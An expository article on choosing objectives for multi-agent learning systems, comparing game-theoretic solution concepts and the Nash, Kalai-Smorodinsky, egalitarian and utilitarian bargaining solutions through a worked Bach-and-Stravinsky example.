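# Choosing Objectives for Multi-Agent Learning Systems: Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts and Human Fairness Norms

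## Background: learning agents, joint outcomes and solution concepts

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, improve their behaviour while acting in the same environment. The agents may be robots sharing warehouse aisles, cars merging onto a motorway, or programs trading in one market. Each agent observes something about the environment's state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents usually begin with policies that are close to random and revise them by trial and error to collect more reward over time. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more than the population average become more common.

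Someone also has to decide what the agents should achieve together. Specifying the reward settles this for a single agent, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, but it may not settle it for several agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the field with a small foraging game in which three robots move around a grid and collect apples. Each robot and each apple has a skill level, and robots can collect an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's level. Suppose first that all three robots receive +1 whenever any of them collects an apple. Success is then easy to define, even if it is hard to achieve, because all the robots have the same total reward to maximize.

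If only the robots that did the lifting are rewarded, each robot gets more by reaching the light apples before the others do, yet it still needs the others for the heavy ones. There are now three totals, and a change that raises one can lower another. Each robot has an objective function, the quantity that its learning process is set to maximise, but no one has specified which combination of the three totals counts as doing well. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever has the better shot, but if the scorer gets a bonus, some of them will shoot instead. Du and colleagues conclude that where individual incentives conflict with the interest of the group, training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to end well for the group. That conclusion also presupposes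 some view of which outcomes are good for the group.

### A game with two good outcomes

A small game from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows the difficulty. Two agents choose at the same time between B and S (for Bach and Stravinsky, two concerts that a couple might attend). The table gives their payoffs, meaning how much each agent values each outcome, with agent 1's payoff first.

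| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The agents may also toss a coin that both can see and let it decide. If the coin selects B with probability p, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2p for agent 1 and 2 − p for agent 2. A fair coin gives (3, 1.5). By varying p, the agents can reach any point on the straight line between (2, 2) and (4, 1), with agent 1 gaining two units for every unit agent 2 gives up. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing, so the disagreement point (the payoffs if no agreement is reached) is (0, 0).

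A designer can use a solution concept to decide which outcome to want. In game theory, this is a rule that takes a description of a game and names the outcome or outcomes that count as its solution. The most widely used is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could raise its own expected payoff by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Both agents playing B is a Nash equilibrium here, and so is both playing S. In a third equilibrium, agent 1 plays B two times in three and agent 2 plays B one time in three. They then miss each other more often than they meet, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for both than either of the other two equilibria.

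An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, the only equilibrium gives each player −3, although both would get −1 if they both cooperated. When a game is repeated and players give enough weight to the future, the folk theorems show that almost any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold that player down to. In the repeated Bach and Stravinsky game, these payoffs include every point on the line between (2, 2) and (4, 1).

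In addition to stability, one can require that an outcome be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. This rules out the third equilibrium and the two failures to coordinate, but nothing on the line, because every move along the line helps one agent at the expense of the other. Individual rationality, the requirement that no agent get less than at the disagreement point, also rules out nothing on the line, because both agents get more than zero everywhere on it.

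A welfare function ranks outcomes for the whole group using its members' payoffs. It might add the payoffs, multiply them, or use only the lowest one. Albrecht and colleagues compare (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). Each pair sums to 6, so addition ranks them equally, but the products are 5, 8 and 9, so multiplication ranks the equal split highest. Welfare functions sometimes agree. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two Pareto-optimal equilibria, (15, 10) and (1, 11), and point out that no impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would prefer (1, 11). They chose another pair of payoffs, (4, 1) and (2, 2), so that reasonable welfare functions would disagree.

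Impartiality is an axiom, a property that a solution concept is required to have. Much of the appeal of axioms is that a designer can argue about them one at a time, before seeing which division they lead to. The Nash bargaining solution and the Shapley value are each based on a short list of axioms. The Nash bargaining solution uses the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point to pick one agreement, and the Shapley value divides a team's payoff among its members.

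Both of these belong to cooperative game theory. Its players are no kinder than those in non-cooperative theory, to which Nash equilibrium belongs, but they can make binding agreements before they play, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. The theorist can therefore ask which agreement they should make without asking who would break it. Learning agents have no built-in way to enforce agreements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car will make room only if the first commits to moving on instead of staying in its lane, and someone has to build a way to make that commitment credible. Until then, a cooperative solution can serve as a target for the system, but it does not predict what the system will do.

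Human groups often rely on norms, which are less formal than contracts. A norm is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour, upheld by sanctions against those who break it. In the repeated game, "both always play B" can be a norm. If one agent switches to S, the other keeps playing B, and the switcher earns nothing until it returns to B. This sanction is mild but sufficient. "Both always play S" would work just as well as a norm.

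### The 2007 debate

Researchers in multi-agent learning had long failed to agree on what a good result would be. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers were pursuing several different goals and seldom said which. The article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007, in a special issue with replies from other researchers. It remains the usual starting point for discussions of what these systems are for.

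Shoham and colleagues noticed that most theorems in the field proved that two copies of a proposed learning rule, playing each other, converge to an equilibrium of the game. They asked why convergence to equilibrium should be the measure of success, and why so few researchers looked at the payoffs the agents obtained. In one of their example games, the row player earns one unit more by playing Down than by playing Up, whatever the column player does.

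| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row player learns this and sticks to Down, the column player will soon learn to answer with Left, and they end at (2, 1). If the row player keeps playing Up, the inferior move, the column player has a reason to switch to Right, and they end at (3, 2), which is better for both. An agent's moves teach its partner how to respond, so a learner that heads for the equilibrium of the single round may teach a response that leaves both worse off. No-regret learning, a family of methods that guarantee an agent will not wish it had played some fixed action throughout, has the same problem. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that guarantee leads to permanent defection.

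They then separated five agendas, each with its own measure of success:

- The computational agenda uses learning as a way to calculate properties of a game, such as an equilibrium. It competes with other algorithms on speed and simplicity.
- The descriptive agenda looks for models of how people, animals or organisations learn, and the test is agreement with their behaviour.
- What they called the normative agenda asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. (The word has nothing to do here with norms, or with what anyone ought to do.)
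- The cooperative prescriptive agenda concerns teams under one designer. The value that the team achieves is what counts, together with the computation, communication and time it needed. Equilibrium seldom matters, because the agents are not free to leave the plan.
- The non-cooperative prescriptive agenda asks how one agent should act to earn a high reward among the opponents it is likely to meet.

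For the last of these, Shoham and colleagues proposed three conditions. A learning rule should do nearly as well as possible against a stated class of opponents, never fall much below the payoff it could guarantee against any opponent, and perform well against copies of itself. None of these conditions requires convergence. They wrote that proving that an arbitrary rule converges to equilibrium is not well motivated in itself.

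Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agreed that there had been a rush to equilibrium. But economists, they wrote, mainly want to describe and predict play, including when it will look like an equilibrium at all. They therefore had little use for the agenda that starts from learning rules already in equilibrium with each other, because it assumes what they want to explain. They also argued that an agent gains little by teaching others in a large population where strangers meet at random, because it will hardly ever meet the same partner again soon. In that setting, a simple rule that ignores the future does nearly as well as a clever one.

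Shoham and colleagues also cited a rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants, noting that players who randomise evenly, as the equilibrium requires, never win such events. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the question is whether the population as a whole looks like an equilibrium, and that the winner's style is no evidence either way, since somebody has to win. This seems right, and it matters beyond rock-paper-scissors because a property of a group need not show up in its most successful member.

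Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, defended equilibrium on different grounds. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. If the population settles at a point and returns to it after small disturbances, that point is a Nash equilibrium. Some equilibria are therefore worth knowing about because systems end up there. Tuyls and Parsons also doubted that the agendas could be kept apart, comparing the field to a stew whose ingredients have taken on each other's flavour. In particular, they merged the two prescriptive agendas. For example, parents who each want only to get their own children to school quickly may still end up sharing the driving. From a distance, the result looks like a form of distributed control, although nobody gave the parents a common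 reward or told them to cooperate.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought the whole discussion was too narrow. A player in simulated robot soccer has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must decide what to do ten times a second with incomplete information. One can in principle model this as a game, but Stone saw little benefit in doing so because there was little hope of finding an equilibrium or any other optimal solution with the methods of the time. For such problems, the open question was which parts of the task, if any, agents could usefully learn.

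There was less disagreement about the central complaint than the titles suggest, and none of the replies defended convergence as a goal in its own right. Tuyls and Parsons valued equilibria as forecasts, which is compatible with everything Shoham and colleagues said about standards. Such a forecast helps little in the Bach and Stravinsky game, because both coordinated outcomes are evolutionarily stable and the designer still has to choose between them. Practice has changed more slowly than opinion. Albrecht and colleagues, who keep only three main agendas (computational, prescriptive and descriptive), report that researchers have adopted equilibria, above all the Nash equilibrium, as the standard solution concept. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) still argues that convergence to equilibrium need not even be a "nice-to-have" property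 of real systems.

### What the criterion is for

The debate was about learning rules, but its main lesson also applies to the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2). A designer has to decide what a criterion is for before asking which criterion is best. It can be used to describe how people divide gains, to recommend a division, to reward an agent as it learns, or to score the finished system in testing. The same formula can serve any of these purposes, but a good argument for using it for one may give no support for using it for another.

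If experiments showed that most pairs of people settle on (2, 2), that would be excellent evidence for anyone building an agent that must anticipate human partners. Concluding that two trading programs ought to settle there would require a further premise, for example that common practice carries some authority, or that users will reject a system that departs from it. Conversely, attractive axioms may justify recommending an outcome that hardly anyone would choose, in which case they do not help predict behavior. Fudenberg and Levine suggested that because learning rules have evolved over a long time, rules that are good advice may also describe what people do. But a rule may have survived because it served the individuals who used it, which is weak evidence that it divides gains well between them.

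Recommendations are also unreliable as rewards, so training can fail even when the welfare function is right. A designer who believes the group's total should be as large as possible may give every agent that total as its reward. As Du and colleagues explain, a shared reward does not show whose action earned it. An agent that happened to do something useless at the time receives the same credit as the one that did the work, and some agents may stop contributing.

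Evaluation metrics can be risky to use as training objectives. Du and colleagues suggest reporting a measure of inequality alongside the sum of rewards, which is useful when presenting results. But if an agent were trained only to minimize the gap between the two payoffs, it would have no reason to prefer (2, 2) to (0, 0), because the gap is zero in both.

### Where the objective enters the system

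After choosing a criterion and its purpose, a designer must still decide where to implement it. The obvious place is the reward. If each agent in the Bach and Stravinsky game received the sum of both payoffs, the two good outcomes would be worth 5 and 4 to each agent. This would remove the conflict but not the coordination problem. Both playing S would still be an equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by switching alone, and learning could get stuck there.

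Another option is to leave the rewards unchanged and select among the equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues show how to do this with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The program's constraints guarantee that no agent can gain by departing from its recommended action, and a separate line specifies what to maximise among the plans that meet these constraints. Albrecht and colleagues maximise the sum of payoffs but note that other objectives would also work. Because the objective is on its own line, a reviewer can see which standard was chosen.

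The rules of interaction matter just as much, and a designer can easily choose an outcome through them without meaning to. If agent 1 moves first in the Bach and Stravinsky game and agent 2 can see the move, agent 1 will play B and get a payoff of 4. If agent 2 moves first, the payoffs are (2, 2). Tuyls and Parsons report a larger case from a study of markets with ten traders. Half the traders began with a bidding strategy that mimics people and half with an automated one, and they gradually switched to whichever earned more. In the model, every trader ended up using the automated strategy when the market matched buyers and sellers only at fixed times, and the human-like one when it could match them after any offer. Economists call the deliberate choice of such rules mechanism design. It is attractive because the designer need not control how the agents make their decisions.

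Finally, the objective can be used in evaluation, to decide which trained agents to release. Which of these options a designer has depends on the designer's role. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish research that takes the side of one participant from research that takes the view of a social planner. The operator of a marketplace can set its rules. A company that trains a negotiating agent for its own use can set that agent's reward and test it, but cannot control the other party's agent. Stastny and colleagues study this second situation. One company may train its agent to insist on B and another may train its agent to insist on S, each for defensible reasons. Both agents will do well in tests against copies of themselves, but when they meet each other they will get (0, 0).

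## Fix the payoffs and compute the bargaining solutions

To use a bargaining solution, a designer must supply the disagreement point and the set of feasible payoffs, meaning every pair of expected payoffs that the agents could reach together. In the Bach and Stravinsky game with its shared coin, the feasible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Theorists usually add every point that can be reached from the triangle by lowering one or both agents' payoffs, reasoning that an agent can always throw payoff away.

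A bargaining solution depends only on the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that two negotiations that share both must get the same answer, however else they differ, and that critics have attacked the theory for this. Need, effort and past promises matter only if the payoffs already reflect them.

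### Four solutions to the running example

Let u1 and u2 be the two agents' payoffs from an agreement, and d1 and d2 their payoffs at the disagreement point. Agent 1's gain from agreeing is u1 − d1.

- The utilitarian solution maximises the sum u1 + u2. It ignores the disagreement point.
- The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains, u1 − d1 and u2 − d2. If several agreements tie, a common tie-break is to make the larger gain as large as possible.
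- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2) among the agreements that give nobody less than the disagreement point.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also needs each agent's best hope. Let b1 be the most that agent 1 could get from any agreement that leaves agent 2 with at least d2, and define b2 in the same way. The solution maximises the smaller of the two fractions (u1 − d1)/(b1 − d1) and (u2 − d2)/(b2 − d2). With two agents, the fractions come out equal.

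If the coin selects B with probability p, the expected payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The sum is 4 + p, so the utilitarian solution is p = 1, with payoffs (4, 1). The smaller payoff is always 2 − p, so the egalitarian solution is p = 0, with payoffs (2, 2). The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which equals 4 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 4.5 when p = 1/2. The Nash solution is therefore a fair coin, with payoffs (3, 1.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its highest possible payoff, which is 4 for the first agent and 2 for the second. The fractions (2 + 2p)/4 and (2 − p)/2 are equal at p = 1/2, where each agent gets three quarters of its highest possible payoff.

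The next table gives the value of p under each solution for this game and for four altered versions discussed below.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1's payoff numbers halved | any p | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1 has an outside option worth 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both playing B pays (4, 1.4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/8 |
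| Rule: B at most half the time | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/7 |

### Why four axioms leave only Nash's answer

Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary, and the argument for it is indirect. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, never proposed the product as a measure of fairness. He listed conditions that a reasonable answer should meet and proved that only one answer meets them. In their modern form there are four:

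- Pareto-optimality, in the sense already given.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one agent's payoff leaves the chosen agreement unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the solution picks an agreement from a large set, it still picks that agreement after some of the others have become unavailable.

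The product rule meets all four axioms, and this is easy to check. For example, an agreement with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it. The proof in the other direction starts from any solution that obeys the axioms and shows that it must pick the agreement with the largest product.

We first subtract each agent's disagreement payoff from its payoffs, then divide the results by the agent's gain at the agreement with the largest product of gains. That agreement is now the point (1, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). By scale invariance, the solution still selects the same agreement. The division multiplies all products by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest product, which is 1.

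The line u1 + u2 = 2 separates the feasible payoffs from any better ones, because no feasible point lies beyond it. Suppose some feasible point (a, b) had a + b > 2. The agents could then randomize, taking (a, b) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. Their expected payoffs would be 1 + t(a − 1) and 1 + t(b − 1), whose product is 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1). When t is small enough, the last term is negligible compared with the positive middle term, so the product exceeds 1. But 1 is the largest feasible product, so no such point exists.

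We can draw a square that has one side on the line, is symmetric about the diagonal u1 = u2, and contains all the feasible payoffs. If the agents could reach every point in the square, symmetry would require equal payoffs and Pareto-optimality would require a point on the line. The solution would then be (1, 1), the only point that meets both requirements.

Finally, we restrict the square to the feasible payoffs. The point (1, 1) is among them, so it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Undoing the rescaling gives the agreement with the largest product in the original units.

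In the running example, the rescaling divides agent 1's payoffs by 3 and agent 2's by 1.5. The outcome (4, 1) becomes (4/3, 2/3) and (2, 2) becomes (2/3, 4/3), so the triangle is already symmetric and the last step is unnecessary. Any solution that obeys the first three axioms must therefore choose (3, 1.5), which is why the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree here. We can't use their agreement in this game to judge which of the two is better.

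### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the controversial axiom. Nash argued that two people who consider an agreement fair should be willing to promise not to pursue others. Critics usually reply that an option can influence a negotiation even if nobody takes it. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this axiom with individual monotonicity and proves that only one solution, different from Nash's, satisfies the new set of axioms. Individual monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows while one agent's highest attainable payoff stays the same, the other agent must not end up worse off.

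The Nash solution fails this test if we change the running example slightly, raising agent 2's payoff when both play B from 1 to 1.4. No outcome is worse for either agent. The product is now (2 + 2p)(2 − 0.6p), which is still rising at p = 1, so the Nash solution moves from a fair coin to always playing B, and agent 2's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. This happens because agent 2 now loses only 0.3 for each unit agent 1 gains, instead of 0.5, so the largest product lies further in agent 1's favour. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, p rises only to 5/8 and agent 2 gets 1.625.

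The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has an awkward case. Suppose a regulator rules that the agents may play B at most half the time. If they were already using a fair coin, this forbids nothing they were doing, and the Nash solution doesn't change. But agent 1's highest possible payoff drops from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to p = 2/7, and agent 1's expected payoff falls from 3 to about 2.57.

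Which failure is worse depends on how the system will change. If agents keep learning, they acquire new options, and a designer may want a guarantee that one agent's new skills do not hurt its partner. An operator who expects to forbid actions occasionally may care more that banning unused actions does not change the agreement. Even Kalai-Smorodinsky offers only a limited guarantee when the feasible set grows, since lifting the regulator's rule enlarges the set but lowers agent 2's payoff by about 0.2. If no agent may ever lose when the feasible set grows, the egalitarian solution is the right choice. Kıbrıs gives Kalai's proof that, under symmetry and a weak form of Pareto-optimality, this strong monotonicity leads to the egalitarian solution, provided that adding a constant to a payoff does not matter.

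The Nash product extends easily to three or more agents, but the axioms behind Kalai-Smorodinsky do not. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, recall a 1979 result by Alvin Roth that no solution for more than two players can satisfy all four axioms. Maximising the smallest fraction may also leave several answers, some of them wasteful. The standard fix is to weaken the monotonicity axiom and maximise the smallest fraction, then the second smallest, and so on.

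### The case for axioms as design targets

One reason to start from axioms, rather than choose a formula by the divisions it produces, is that a sufficient list of axioms leaves no free parameter to adjust afterwards. Han and colleagues recommend that practitioners first decide which properties matter in the application and let those determine the solution. Someone who needs independence from units and individual monotonicity would use Kalai-Smorodinsky, while someone who cares more about strong monotonicity would use the egalitarian solution. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes a similar point in reinforcement learning terms in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* The solutions are different ways of turning several returns into one number, and choosing among them means choosing an axiom, whatever optimiser the designer uses.

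Axioms also make the choice easier to inspect. Both companies can accept or reject the requirement that the answer must not depend on the units in which either states its rewards, but a reviewer has little basis for disputing a weight of 0.37 on some fairness term. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) starts from axioms to design a score for evolutionary algorithms that serve several decision-makers. The usual practice was to average a quality score over the parties, but this average can improve while one party does much worse. The paper sets four requirements, including symmetry and a preference for balanced gains, and then proves that a score based on the Nash product meets all of them.

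The proof can also serve as an explanation. If agent 2's owner asks why the system aims at 1.5 when 2 was available, the answer is that the two agents are in identical positions when payoffs are measured in suitable units, that agents in identical positions should get equal payoffs, and that no agreement gives both of them more. The owner can check each step by hand. The axioms also suggest ways to test the software, such as doubling one agent's rewards, swapping the agents, or deleting an action that neither uses, and checking whether the computed agreement changes when it should not.

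A model with no fairness axioms also supports the Nash solution. Two players take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. A responder can get δ times the proposer's share by refusing and proposing next, so the proposer has to offer exactly that and keeps 1/(1 + δ). This is two thirds of the pie when δ is 0.5, but only 0.526 when δ is 0.9 and 0.5025 when it is 0.99. As players become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a negotiation result means almost nothing unless the report gives the protocol and the discount factor.

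None of this shows that the axioms are right. Each solution is unique only relative to a list of axioms, and replacing one axiom changes the solution. Kıbrıs warns that an axiom need not be desirable in every application, and one that sounds harmless in general may look bad in a case like agent 2's loss of 0.1. Experiments are needed to determine whether people share these axioms. At most, a designer can claim that the method shows where the value judgement lies.

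### Reward units and comparisons between agents

The scale of a reward is often arbitrary. A developer may give an agent +1 or +100 for an apple, and a single agent's best policy is the same either way. With several agents, the choice of scale can change the outcome. If we halve agent 1's rewards in the running example, the payoffs of the two good outcomes become (2, 1) and (1, 2), though nothing about the agents has changed. When the coin selects the first outcome with probability p, the expected payoffs are (1 + p, 2 − p). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are still p = 1/2. The egalitarian solution moves from p = 0 to p = 1/2, where the payoffs are now equal. The payoffs sum to 3 for every p, so the utilitarian solution is no longer unique.

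Two of the four solutions therefore give an owner a reason to choose units strategically. Under the utilitarian solution, it pays to exaggerate: if agent 2's owner more than doubles agent 2's numbers, the sum falls as p rises, and the choice flips from (4, 1) to (2, 2). Under the egalitarian solution it pays to understate. Halving its numbers raised agent 1's payoff, in the old units, from 2 to 3. Neither trick works on the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. (Garrido-Merchán lists Kalai-Smorodinsky as dependent on scale, which is a mistake. Dividing by b1 − d1 cancels any change of units.)

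Scale invariance protects against multiplying a payoff by a constant, but not against other distortions. Kıbrıs considers a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1, where the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t. All four solutions allow t = 1/2, and three of them require it. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of t, which describes a country more averse to risk, the Nash solution falls to t = 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38. Each party does best by claiming to mind risk less than it does. A learning agent that maximises expected reward is neutral towards risk in its own reward numbers, so a designer who compresses large rewards to stabilise training makes the same kind of change and may have reduced that agent's share.

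The choice of units raises the question of whether payoffs can be compared between agents. Stastny and colleagues explain that theorists usually justify scale invariance by assuming that such comparisons are impossible. The utilitarian solution requires them to be possible, since adding two agents' payoffs makes no sense unless a unit means the same to both, as *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* makes explicit. The egalitarian solution also requires comparing gains between agents.

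Nash's own barter example shows how his solution works without comparing one person's utility with another's. Bill and Jack swap some belongings, and under the Nash solution Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. These numbers don't show that Jack got the worse deal, because, as Nash stressed, the utility scales are arbitrary. If Jack's scale had run from 0 to 1,000, the same trade would have given him a much larger number. If the two can also pay each other and value money at roughly a constant rate, the Nash solution gives them equal profits.

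Real applications tend to fall between the two. Han and colleagues treat the choice of one prediction model for several groups as a bargain between the groups. In one of their cases, a model uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of the non-white group. Minimax regret, an existing criterion, compares how far each group falls short of its own best model in absolute units. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over a baseline that ignores age, but it made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, by 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. In 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature they examined, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

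This is good evidence that absolute units can mislead, but it does not prove that fractions are always better. The error had the same units for both groups, so someone could reasonably hold that a large improvement for one group outweighs the other group losing most of a small improvement. Leaving a group worse off than it would be with no model is harder to defend, but a constraint alone could prevent that. A designer should compare payoffs between parties when they share a measure that has meaning outside the software, such as money, minutes or injuries. When the numbers are only training signals, the scale-invariant solutions are safer.

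### The disagreement point

Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify each agent's fallback and usually leave it implicit. Leaving it out of the formula sets it to zero, which can select the wrong outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −3 if they both defect. The product of the raw payoffs is 1 for cooperation and 9 for mutual defection, so a program that maximised it would select defection. With the disagreement point at (−3, −3), the product of the gains is 4 for cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

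The error is harder to spot when the payoffs are positive. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 2 per round to agent 1's reward, whatever happens. The bonus doesn't change what agent 1 should do, but it moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (2, 0). If the developer uses the new point, the Nash solution is still a fair coin. If the developer keeps using (0, 0), the product becomes (4 + 2p)(2 − p), or 8 − 2p², and the program chooses p = 0.

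A genuine outside option for agent 1 changes every solution except the utilitarian one, which stays at p = 1. Under the original payoffs, if agent 1 can earn 2 elsewhere when talks fail and agent 2 still gets nothing, their gains from agreement are 2p and 2 − p. The product of the gains, 4p − 2p², rises until p = 1, so the Nash solution gives payoffs of (4, 1). The egalitarian solution equalizes the gains at p = 2/3, with payoffs of 10/3 and 4/3. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the same answer because each agent's largest possible gain is now 2. For any outside option x between 0 and 2, the Nash solution is p = (2 + x)/4, Kalai-Smorodinsky is p = 4/(8 − x) and the egalitarian solution is p = x/3.

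Whether the outside option should count for so much is debatable. Agent 1 was already getting 3 under the Nash solution, which is more than it could earn elsewhere, so it would have had no reason to leave. On another view, known as deal-me-out, an outside option matters only if it beats what the agent would get anyway, and experiments with people have compared the two views. The formula also raises a moral question, because it treats a strong fallback the same whether it came from hard work or from starting out rich. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study how the maker of a general-purpose AI model and a firm that adapts it might share revenue. They found that the two may share profits even if one has much higher costs, because the adapting firm can walk away and leave the other without a product. This describes bargaining power fairly well, but justifying the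 division on that basis takes a further argument.

For learning agents, the designer can usually choose from several fallbacks, such as the payoffs from failing to coordinate, the returns from an existing system, or the maximin value, which is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the running example, agent 1 can guarantee 4/3 by playing B a third of the time, and agent 2 can guarantee 2/3 by playing B two thirds of the time. With (4/3, 2/3) as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give a fair coin, but the egalitarian solution moves from p = 0 to p = 2/9.

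*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) uses the maximin value as the fallback and shows why a fallback is needed with an example in which each player can guarantee itself 0.3. The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of payoffs by giving the first player 0.1 and the second 1.8, so the first player gets less than it could secure alone. The egalitarian solution gives each player more than 0.9.

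The fallback should also be hard for the agents to influence. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where players can make threats. If agent 1 could credibly threaten to reduce agent 2's payoff by one unit whenever talks failed, the disagreement point would be (0, −1) and the Nash solution would move from a fair coin to (4, 1). A designer who estimates the fallback by observing failed cooperation may therefore reward an agent for making failure worse for the other agent. Fixing the fallback in advance, from a separate baseline, removes that incentive.

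### When the agents cannot share a coin

The theory so far assumes that the set of feasible payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A shared coin guarantees this. If each agent tosses its own fair coin instead, they coordinate only half the time and get (1.5, 0.75), half of what the shared coin would give them. If they cannot randomise at all, the only good outcomes left are (4, 1) and (2, 2). Neither bargaining solution distinguishes between them, because both outcomes have a Nash product of 4 and a smaller Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction of one half.

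Theorists have responded by allowing a solution to return a set. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions (2025)* defines the Nash solution as all the agreements with the largest product and restates the axioms for sets. *Rational Bargaining (2026)* proposes an axiom of rational choice that imposes no restriction when the feasible set is convex, and shows that both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions violate it when the set is nonconvex. When a solution returns several agreements, the agents still need a way to pick the same one.

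The designer can sometimes ignore the gap in the feasible set and do the calculation as if the set were convex. Han and colleagues proved that when prediction models have a convex loss (an error measure in which any local minimum is also a global minimum) and a convex range of parameters, a single model can match any Pareto-optimal result achieved by mixing models at random. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, and Han and colleagues leave large, overparameterised models as an open problem.

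Agents that meet repeatedly can use a simple substitute for the coin. In the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, both players know the target share of rounds for each joint action and always play the one furthest behind its target. In the running example, they alternate between B and S, so their payoffs average (3, 1.5) over every two rounds. Both players must compute the same target.

### When payoffs come from learning

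In practice, the designer estimates the payoffs from trial runs, so they contain errors, and some solutions are more sensitive to these errors than others. The utilitarian solution can change abruptly. In the version with halved units, every p gives the same sum, so estimating agent 1's better outcome at 2.01 instead of 2 moves the solution to p = 1. The same error would move the Nash solution only from p = 0.5 to about 0.505.

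The egalitarian solution can also jump. Tossou and colleagues describe two games that are almost impossible to tell apart from data. In one, the egalitarian payoffs are slightly above one half for both players. In the other, they are one half and one. Players who act on the wrong game, seeking a slight gain for the worse-off player, can reduce the other's payoff by nearly half a unit in every round. This makes the solution slow to learn. The total shortfall after T rounds must grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3), whereas the usual rate for a single learner is the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000. Their algorithm nearly achieves the T^(2/3) rate, so it is close to the best possible.

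Kalai-Smorodinsky has a different weakness because it divides by each party's possible gain. Han and colleagues' bound on the error is inversely proportional to the smallest such gain, so the calculation can be unreliable when one party has little to gain. The solution also needs more experiments, because estimating b1 and b2 means finding out how well the system could do for each agent alone. If training falls short for one agent, the estimate of its best payoff will be too low, and so will its share. Errors in the fallback matter too. By the formula above, overestimating agent 1's fallback by 0.4 moves the Nash coin by 0.1. A designer should repeat the calculation over the plausible range of estimates and report how far the chosen agreement moves.

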